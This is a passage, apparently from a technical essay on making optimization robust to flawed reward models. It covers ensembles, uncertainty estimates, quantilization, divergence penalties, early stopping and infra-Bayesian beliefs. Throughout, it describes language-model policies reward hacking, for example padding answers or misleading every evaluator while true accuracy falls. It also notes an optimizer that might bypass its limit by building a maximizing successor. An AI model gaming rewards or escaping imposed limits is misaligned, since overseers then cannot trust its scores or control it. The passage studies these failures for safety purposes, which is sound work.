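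The other suggestion amounts to minimizing Kurtz and van Parys's adversarial regret, using the correlation instead of the size of the prediction error. Liu and colleagues haven't tested it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have mostly used a simpler kind of set, an ensemble of separately trained reward models. They can optimize the average score, the lowest score (maximin over a short list), or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

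Using synthetic preference labels, Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles were effective against reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human annotators and reached a more qualified conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches them human preferences. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and did so more when their members had different pretraining. But several of the hacks they examined worked against every ensemble, because all the members made the same mistake.

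Eisenstein and colleagues make a related point about uncertainty sets derived mathematically from the preference data. These sets cover the uncertainty from having few comparisons, but not what the model can't represent because of its pretraining, so collecting more comparisons can shrink the set around the wrong answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain from optimizing a proxy carries over to the true reward if the two are close on average over the answers the model gives before training. Averaging several reward models brings the proxy closer to the true reward if their errors cancel. However, strong optimization moves the model away from the answers on which closeness was measured.

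Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when errors don't cancel. Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J).

As J grows, this variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero. With ρ = 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of models reduces the variance only as much as averaging two independent ones.

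They then have a generator produce K candidate answers and keep the one with the highest average score. If the errors in these averages are normally distributed with variance v, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, ignoring errors shared by all answers to a prompt. The table uses σ = 1 and K = 100.

| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Variance v | Limit on the expected overstatement |
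|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises each limit by 41%. The bound also covers a generator that adapts its proposals to earlier scores, but only if the errors don't grow as it adapts. That condition may not hold when the generator is trained against the reward models.

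Disagreement between the models can't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every model's error. All the scores stay the same, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. The pollution in the budget problem is an error of this kind, since u1 and u2 assign the even split the same value, which is too high.

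Finding shared errors therefore requires outside evidence. Researchers often use one stronger model as the standard, but its noise then looks like an error that all the weaker models share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with independent errors removes this distortion. They recommend standards of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate model; two closely related language models would be a poor choice.

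Recent experiments agree with the theory. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judgements of other models, without access to the correct answers. Training was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but in both cases accuracy rose at first and then, after long enough training, fell while the reward kept rising. The model trained with several evaluators had apparently found ways of answering that misled all of them.

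Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model environment, averaging five 70-million-parameter reward models.

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |
| Max-Min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |

The policy trained on the ensemble has the highest proxy reward of the three trained policies and the lowest true reward. Its gain in true reward over the reference policy is less than half that of Max-Min. But the ensemble was a weak one, because its five models shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that such models make the same mistakes. The comparison therefore supports limiting how far a policy moves, rather than averaging near-copies of one reward model. It doesn't show how well a more varied ensemble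 would do, and Liu and colleagues point out that a designer could use an ensemble as the proxy in their method.

### Reward models with error bars

A designer can also have a single reward model estimate how uncertain each of its scores is. Hahami and colleagues show that the three ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of the entropic formula, applied to the spread of possible rewards for an answer. Their paper is theoretical, with no training runs, but they give two practical warnings.

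Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward can value an answer lower than any reward model in the set does. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 10 and two score it at 0, so the average is 8 and the variance is 16. With the penalty parameter at 0.5, the exact formula values the answer at 0.8, while the variance rule subtracts the full 16 and values it at −8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to estimate anything more detailed. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

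Uncertainty also doesn't automatically make an optimizer cautious. A standard Bayesian derivation, which treats a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal, gives the same formula with the signs reversed. Uncertainty then raises an answer's value, and training pushes the policy toward the answers whose rewards are most uncertain. The caution comes from the adversary, which the designer has to choose to include.

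Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained language models with an estimate of uncertainty. They used group relative policy optimization, a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer.

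They illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four answers is short and useful, and the reward model gives it 8. Another is long, full of bold type and repeated buzzwords, and gets 20. The four scores average 9, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Training then discourages the useful answer because one inflated score raised the average.

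Their reward model predicts several quantiles of each answer's reward instead of one number. The median serves as the score, and the width of an interval around it measures the uncertainty. They use held-out examples to set how wide the intervals must be to contain the true reward at a target rate, such as 90% of the time. During training, they treat scores with wide intervals as noisy and give those answers less weight in the advantage. This method needs only one reward model, so it avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble.

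Pan and colleagues report better-calibrated reward models, less reward hacking and better-aligned language models than with the standard method or baselines that ignore uncertainty. Their experiments used three preference datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

The guarantee on the intervals assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. This is roughly true at the start of training. As the policy learns to score higher, its answers drift away from those examples, and an interval can then be narrow and wrong. The padded answer loses influence only if its interval is wide. If the annotators had liked buzzwords too, the interval would have been narrow, and the answer would have kept its full advantage.

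## Limiting how far the optimizer may go

The training methods described so far all depend on an estimate of how wrong the reward might be, such as a correlation or an interval, and a strong optimizer will exploit any mistake in that estimate. Another approach is to optimize less, so that the optimizer rarely reaches errors in the reward, even if nobody knows where they are.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known version, the quantilizer, in 2015. The designer starts with a trusted distribution D over actions. For example, D could be the actions people take in a job, weighted by how often they take them. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of D's probability. It then picks one of them at random, weighted by D. With q = 1 it imitates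 people, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer limited to things people might do.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. It drops some actions and divides the probability of the rest by q (or by a little more at the cutoff), so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and adding up over actions, gives

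Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. The quantilizer never uses the cost function c, so the bound also applies to harms that nobody has listed.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that no other strategy does better under this kind of cost limit. If a rule gave some action a probability above D(a)/q, all the cost might lie on that action, and the rule would break the bound. Every rule that guarantees the bound must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q, and the highest-scoring way to do so is to give the best actions their maximum probability first. Maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions does not guarantee such a bound. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that does this tends to settle on one fixed action, which may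 carry unlimited hidden cost.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends drawing N actions from D and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, which has probability at most N × D(a), so the expected cost is at most N times that of D. This needs no special training, but it takes N samples per decision. Building the selection into a trained system is harder, and a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls it an open problem.

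### Where the bound is weak

The bound multiplies whatever risk the trusted distribution already carries. If ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of 0.05, a 0.01-quantilizer's bound is 5.

Quantilizing helps little when good actions are rare. If people would find an excellent plan once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in ten thousand. Finding it reliably requires a q of about one in a million. If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is then 1,000.

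Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster happens only if ten successive choices all come from the top 1%. People would cause it with probability 10⁻²⁰, while an agent that applies a 0.01-quantilizer to each choice causes it every time. A designer who knows that harms add up across choices can still rely on the factor of 100. The safe alternative is to quantilize whole sequences of choices, so that the factor of 100 covers all ten together. This is about as selective as taking the top 63% each time.

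The harm also has to be counted without subtracting any benefits. Suppose 99% of people's actions each do 1 unit of unrecorded good, and the other 1% each do 99 units of unrecorded harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization has the best guarantee when the unrecorded part of an action's value has an upper limit. If it has only a lower limit, either full optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

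Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee.

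### Combining the limit with a set

A quantilizer needs a score to rank actions by, and an admissible value set can supply it. Let v(a) be the worst score that any member gives action a, and w(a) its endorsed value. Define the cost c(a) as the amount by which v(a) exceeds w(a), or zero if it doesn't. If k is the average of c under the trusted distribution, then

expected endorsed value ≥ expected worst score − k/q,

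where both expectations are for the quantilizer. If the endorsed values are a mixture of members, k is zero. If the set is wrong, the last term limits the damage.

In the budget problem, there is 40 to spend and pollution is the omitted side effect. Suppose people have always split their spending evenly between a and b, with totals that average 2 and exceed s with probability e^(−s/2). Their average loss from pollution is then 0.4, so k = 0.4.

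| q | Average total spent | Guaranteed endorsed value | Actual endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11.2 | −28.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 | 20.4 | −3,980 | −0.6 |
| Maximin without a limit | 40 | none | −40 |

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2. At smaller q it is very conservative, because it must hold even if all the harm comes from the largest totals.

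The designer needs to know k to choose q = 0.2, but doesn't need to know about pollution. People only have to report how far ordinary plans fall short of their scores. With the earlier noise of 1, about 100 judgements give an estimate of k with a standard error of 0.13. But a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million would add 1 to k, and 100 judgements would almost certainly miss it.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* develops this way of setting the limit. It starts from a learned distribution over utility functions and a tested bound on how well that distribution describes ordinary behaviour, then derives how much optimization the bound justifies. Strong optimization requires very high certainty about values. The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy.

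A commenter on that post objected that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem. This is true of quantilization, which applies maximin to all the value functions that fall short of the score by at most k on average under D. The designer has replaced a list of values with a much larger set, described by the trusted distribution D and the number k. A value can now be in the set even if nobody thought of it, but the endorsed values are still outside the set if k is too low.

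### Penalties on average divergence

The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty in language-model training is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new model and its probability under the original. A huge increase in the probability of a very rare output can therefore add almost nothing to the penalty.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a heavy-tailed proxy reward can defeat the penalty completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like. For example, a policy can raise the total probability of the outputs that score above a threshold t to 10/t.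 Those outputs then contribute at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is.

The table compares a heavy tail, where the original chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Divergence, light tail | Divergence, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 | 1 million |
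| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

With a light tail, the gain always requires about 10 units of divergence, but with a heavy tail the required divergence falls almost to zero as t rises. If the extreme scores are errors, people get essentially what the original model gave them, because nearly all outputs are unchanged. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, although the rare outputs could also be disasters.

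Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit when error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit. They doubt that error and utility are independent in practice. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Using the best input from an adversarial search 1% of the time required 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

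The chi-squared penalty from the previous section reacts strongly to these policies, as the last column shows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of limits that includes it, the Rényi divergences. The order α of the divergence sets how heavily it counts large increases in probability. It approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α falls to 1, and depends only on chi-squared at α = 2. The best policy under such a limit multiplies each output's original probability by an amount proportional to

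(reward − threshold)^(1/(α − 1)),

and drops every output below the threshold. At α = 2 the boost is proportional to the excess reward. As α grows, the exponent falls to zero and all outputs above the threshold get the same boost, which is quantilization.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in the table. For power laws with finite variance, a limit on chi-squared still bounds the average, because the gain is at most the standard deviation times √χ². In their experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to a separate "gold" reward than the usual penalty did. In some of these experiments, they had deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed. The theorem limits only how far the proxy can rise, so true value may still fall.

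*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to train the reward model itself to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and reports that policies can then do without a divergence penalty. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the policy much worse. Without the penalty, safety depends on the reward model being pessimistic about the answers it would otherwise overrate.

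Checking the reward on typical outputs doesn't solve the problem, because typical outputs rarely contain the errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that produces a bad output once in a thousand times and an automated judge that wrongly scores bad outputs 1 point above good ones. The judge's average error is tiny, but training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score), so with β = 10 the trained model produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

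Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs and each expert label corrects the judge on one of them. By their theorem, there is a 95% probability that at least a fifth of the trained model's outputs would still be bad after 1.8 million labels on the original model's outputs. About 20,000 labels are enough if the designer takes them from what they call the envelope, which favours outputs that could become common if the model were trained on some reward close to the judge's. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels from the envelope reduced reward hacking, unlike labels on the original model's outputs. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which they concede a designer usually can't verify.

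### Stopping early

A designer can also stop the optimizer before it reaches the proxy's maximum. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. They represent each policy by its occupancy, so that every reward function is a direction and the attainable policies form a solid with flat faces. The optimizer first moves in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

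Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, some reward in that range falls as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy's rate of increase is proportional to cos φ, so the designer should stop when this rate drops below sin θ times its maximum, which is half the maximum for θ = 30 degrees. If the rate only declines along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, stopping there gives the highest worst-case reward of any point on the path.

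True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Early stopping also applies maximin to a set, here all the rewards within θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

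### Choosing the cap

The simplest limit in the budget problem is a cap on total spending. With a budget of 40 and a cap of m, maximin still splits the spending equally, with m/2 for each good. If the strength of the side effect is c, people get m − cm², which is better than spending nothing as long as c is below 1/m. A cap of 5 is therefore safe for strengths up to 0.2, four times the true strength, while a cap of 20 leaves no margin. A cap also protects the reserve, even though no member of the set gives the reserve any weight.

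But a cap restricts only the quantity that someone thought to restrict. If the first unit spent on *a* poisons a river, a cap of 5 doesn't prevent the harm. A quantilizer would limit the expected harm as long as people rarely buy what causes it.

Someone must still choose the number, and feedback on small totals is a poor guide to it. Under the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues, a useful intermediate level exists in their model, but the law doesn't provide a way to find it in practice.

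There will also be pressure to raise the cap. Each increase raises every member's score, even beyond the best total of 10, so anyone looking only at the scores sees steady improvement. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about quantilization, where raising the risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* concedes that people will be tempted to bypass its limit.

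The optimizer may also remove the limit by building a successor that maximizes. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if that action is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This is plausible if the distribution is based on the actions of budget planners, but less plausible if it is based on those of engineers who build optimizers.

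## Representing an unmodelled world with infra-Bayesian beliefs

A cap or a quantilizer limits the damage an optimizer can do with wrong hypotheses, but doesn't correct them. Infra-Bayesianism changes what counts as a hypothesis, so that a hypothesis can be true without describing the whole world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory deals with uncertainty about the world and treats the way outcomes are scored as fixed.

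### Why a Bayesian learner cannot list the world

Each hypothesis a Bayesian learner considers is a complete description that assigns a probability to every possible course of events. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains what follows if the prior gives the true description any positive probability. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the learner's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities of what happens, provided it keeps following the same policy. It may still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy. If the true description has probability zero, the theorem does not guarantee that the forecasts converge.

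Gelb gives the example of a learner who watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after h heads in n flips is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The forecast from this formula, Laplace's rule of succession, converges to the true bias if there is one. The formula also gives reasonable forecasts for some coins that break the assumption. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast possible with a fixed bias.

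Now suppose the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run of heads, just before a run of tails, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3. At the end of successive runs of tails, it gives tails a probability of 0.60, then 0.65, approaching 2/3. In the long run, the rule gives the wrong side the higher probability for about the first third of each run, and these stretches keep getting longer. Someone who predicted a repeat of the last flip would be wrong only once per run.

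Adding the doubling pattern to the list would solve the problem for this coin, but forecasts based on the longer list would fail on another coin. For any forecasting rule, there is a sequence in which the next flip is heads exactly when the rule gives heads a probability below one half. On this sequence, the rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, however long it learns. Computing the sequence takes only slightly more work than computing the rule.

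An agent inside its world faces a similar obstacle. It has to do calculations with every hypothesis on its list, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The list therefore can't include an exact description of a world that contains the agent. On AXRP, Kosoy argued more intuitively that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of your own action, because you might hear it and do the opposite. The same problem arises when an agent plans to modify itself, or when two agents try to model each other. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is easy to compute, since they give this false claim a probability of one.

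A reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner needs to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell which function it is by asking about a network of n points in which every pair is linked, because the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. Escaping the problem in practice would take a list of hypotheses that someone can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe. I find the reply convincing, though it is a plausibility argument and not a proof.

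### Credal sets and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is zero but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. It can represent this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be zero. The odd-numbered bits can then follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce.

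This is a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions, so it contains every mixture of the distributions in it. Averaging the whole set into one distribution would defeat the purpose, because the average assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If they were fair coin flips under the average, for example, the agent would be certain that half of them will be ones in the long run.

The agent values a plan by its lower expectation. If f is the return the plan yields in each possible course of events, and C is the credal set, then

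lower expectation of f = min over P in C of E_P[f].

The agent picks the plan with the highest lower expectation, which is maximin applied to probabilities. Kosoy and Appel describe the minimum in the formula as the choice of an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution. They call this opponent "Murphy", after the law that anything that can go wrong will. The agent usually does better than the lower expectation, since no real opponent is picking the distribution.

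In the example, a ticket that pays 1 if the next even bit is zero has a lower expectation of 1. A ticket that pays 1 if the next odd bit is zero has a lower expectation of 0, and so does one that pays 1 if that bit is one. But the two odd-bit tickets together always pay 1, so the pair is worth 1 although each is worth 0 alone. Under a single probability distribution, values add up, so the two tickets' separate values would have to sum to 1. Kosoy prefers to define infra-Bayesian beliefs directly by the values they give to every possible ticket. These values need only satisfy two conditions, that a better ticket is never worth less and that a mixture of tickets is worth at least the average of their separate values.

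If the true distribution is in the credal set, the plan's expected return is at least its lower expectation. This requires much less than having the exact truth on a list, because the world only needs to have the property that defines the set. But if some even bits are ones, the world lacks that property, and the first ticket's guarantee of 1 is false. Using the set of all distributions avoids this error, but it gives both odd-bit tickets and the even-bit ticket a guarantee of 0.

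### A bet against a predictor

Gelb uses a bet to show how the difference affects a decision. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of correct answers are equally likely. An agent called Omega picks one of the questions and offers another player a bet on it. The player can decline or give an answer, which wins $1.10 if correct and loses $1 if wrong. Omega is very good at predicting both the correct answers and what the player will say.

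Bob is a Bayesian, so he has one probability distribution over the correct answers and Omega's choice of question. He also assumes that what he says has no effect on which answer is correct. Whatever his distribution, one of the two answers to the question he hears has a probability of at least one half. Betting on that answer therefore seems to be worth at least

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05,

and he bets. But the answers he would give to the two questions are both correct only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His actual average is

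0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475,

so he loses about 48 cents a round on bets that each looked favourable.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, also believes that the four combinations are equally likely, but she assumes nothing about how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains every distribution that fits this description. If she plans to answer yes to both questions, her expected return is −0.475 under a distribution in which Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Every other plan for answering does just as badly under some distribution in the set. Declining yields 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

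Bob could also decline if his prior included the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong. Gelb finds this an odd causal structure for Bob to have to postulate, and it would require Bob to model a predictor that is modelling him. Ingrid avoids this by not modelling Omega's choice at all. But this means she also declines when Omega picks at random, and misses the 5 cents a round that Bob would gain.

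Ingrid's refusal also depends on Omega being able to predict anything she might do. If she could toss a coin after hearing the question, and Omega couldn't predict the result, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. Guessing this way would then guarantee an average gain of 5 cents, so maximin would recommend it. Kosoy and Appel avoid assuming that such a coin exists. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or a predictor might read it.

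### Affine measures and two kinds of mixture

Credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance. An agent that updates its beliefs along the way needs to keep two more numbers for each distribution. An affine measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, where neither number is negative. It gives a return f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After an observation, the scale measures how likely the distribution made that observation, and the offset measures the expected return from the cases the observation ruled out.

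An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of them gives. In the finite version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the set must also be normalized so that a return of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a return of 1 in every case is worth 1. Many affine measures in the set never affect the lower expectation. One can drop any that never gives a lower value than some other measure in the set, and any that is a mixture of others, just as one can keep only the corners of a polygon of value functions.

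Infradistributions can be combined in two ways. In a weighted mixture, each hypothesis has a probability. Murphy picks the worst affine measure within each hypothesis separately, and the agent averages the results:

value = w1 × (lower expectation under hypothesis 1) + w2 × (lower expectation under hypothesis 2).

A Knightian mixture assigns no weights to its hypotheses. The agent pools their affine measures and Murphy picks from the pool, so the value is the smaller of the two lower expectations.

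Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a team wins. One hypothesis puts the chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.5, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the ticket is worth (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. In a Knightian mixture it is worth 0.3, and the second hypothesis does not affect the value.

The two kinds of mixture can also be nested. An infra-Bayesian agent typically has a weighted mixture of hypotheses, each of which contains Knightian uncertainty. It is therefore Bayesian about which partial description of the world is right, and uses maximin only for what each description leaves open.

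### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. This can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty between two hypotheses about an event L. The first gives L a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If L doesn't happen, the return is 1 whatever the agent does. If L happens, the agent chooses between a safe act that returns 0.5 and a risky act that returns 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second.

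Before anything happens, the agent can compare two plans for what to do after L.

| Plan | Expected return, first hypothesis | Expected return, second hypothesis | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Safe | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.55 |

The risky plan is clearly better. It goes wrong only under the second hypothesis, where the agent will probably never have to choose.

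Then L happens. If the agent conditions each hypothesis on L, the risky act returns 1 under one and 0 under the other, so it guarantees only 0. The safe act guarantees 0.5, and the agent switches to it. Multiplying each hypothesis's returns by the probability it gave L, 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, doesn't help by itself. The risky act still guarantees 0, and the safe act guarantees 0.05. The second hypothesis now has more influence on the minimum because its low probability for L has shrunk all its values.

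The infra-Bayesian update also carries forward the return from the case where L fails. For an affine measure with distribution μ, scale λ and offset b, the update is

new scale = λ × μ(L)

new offset = b + λ × (expected return under μ from cases where L fails),

and the new distribution is μ conditioned on L. In the second line, those cases contribute their return multiplied by their probability. The first hypothesis gets a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, while the second gets a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9.

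| What the agent keeps after L | Risky act under the two hypotheses | Safe act under the two hypotheses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned distributions | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Safe |
| Distributions and scales | 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.05 | Safe |
| Distributions, scales and offsets | 1 and 0.9 | 0.55 and 0.95 | Risky |

The last row reproduces the values from before L, so the agent keeps its plan. This property is called dynamic consistency.

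The agent then renormalizes, which doesn't affect the ranking of its options. Before this step, a return of 0 in every remaining case is worth 0.1, the smaller offset, and a return of 1 is worth 1. Subtracting 0.1 from every value and dividing by 0.9 makes the values run from 0 to 1 again. The first hypothesis becomes an ordinary distribution again, with a scale of 1 and no offset. The second has a scale of about 0.11 and an offset of about 0.89, so whatever the agent does now, its value under that hypothesis lies between 0.89 and 1. The risky act is now worth 0.89 and the safe act 0.5.

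If the agent has only one distribution, the same steps give Bayes' rule. The subtraction reduces the offset to 0, and dividing by the probability of L restores the scale to 1. The offset matters only when Murphy has several affine measures to choose from.

Kosoy and Appel introduce the offset with an example in which both hypotheses make the observation equally likely, so the scales don't affect the choice. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says; if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that only conditions is indifferent between the two words,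 since each yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Including the offsets, 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, makes "tails" worth 0.5 again and "heads" 0.25. If saying "heads" after the coin landed heads yielded 0.1 instead of 0 in the second environment, the agent that only conditions would strictly prefer "heads", contrary to its earlier plan of always saying "tails".

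An agent that expects to abandon the risky plan after L has a guarantee of 0.55 at the outset instead of 0.9, so it would give up as much as 0.35 of guaranteed return for a device that held it to the plan. The infra-Bayesian update makes the device unnecessary. The higher guarantee is a reason to follow the plan even after L, though one might object that the agent should by then care only about what can still happen. If the second hypothesis is true, following the plan gets the agent nothing, when it could have had 0.5 by switching. The case for consistency is weaker when the agent has become better at reasoning since making the plan, because it then has less reason to trust the plan.

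Unlike Bayes' rule, this update makes the agent's beliefs depend on how it scores outcomes, because the offset depends on the return the agent would have received if L had failed. Two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can therefore end up with different infradistributions if they score outcomes differently. In this example, if the return without L were 0 instead of 1, both offsets would be 0 and the agent would choose the safe act. It takes the risk only if the return without L is above 0.5625.

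In 1993, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one. Kosoy says the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it connects sets of probabilities to reinforcement learning theory.

### Worlds that depend on the agent's plan

Predictors like Omega create a further difficulty because the world then depends on the agent's policy, not only on its actions. In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis normally describes how the environment responds to actions, so it cannot express the claim that Omega's prediction will match the agent's choice.

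In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent could leave the prediction open and let Murphy pick it, but that alone would lead the agent to take both boxes, which is the wrong answer. Murphy can pick a wrong prediction and leave the closed box empty, so taking only that box guarantees nothing, while taking both guarantees the $1,000 in the open one.

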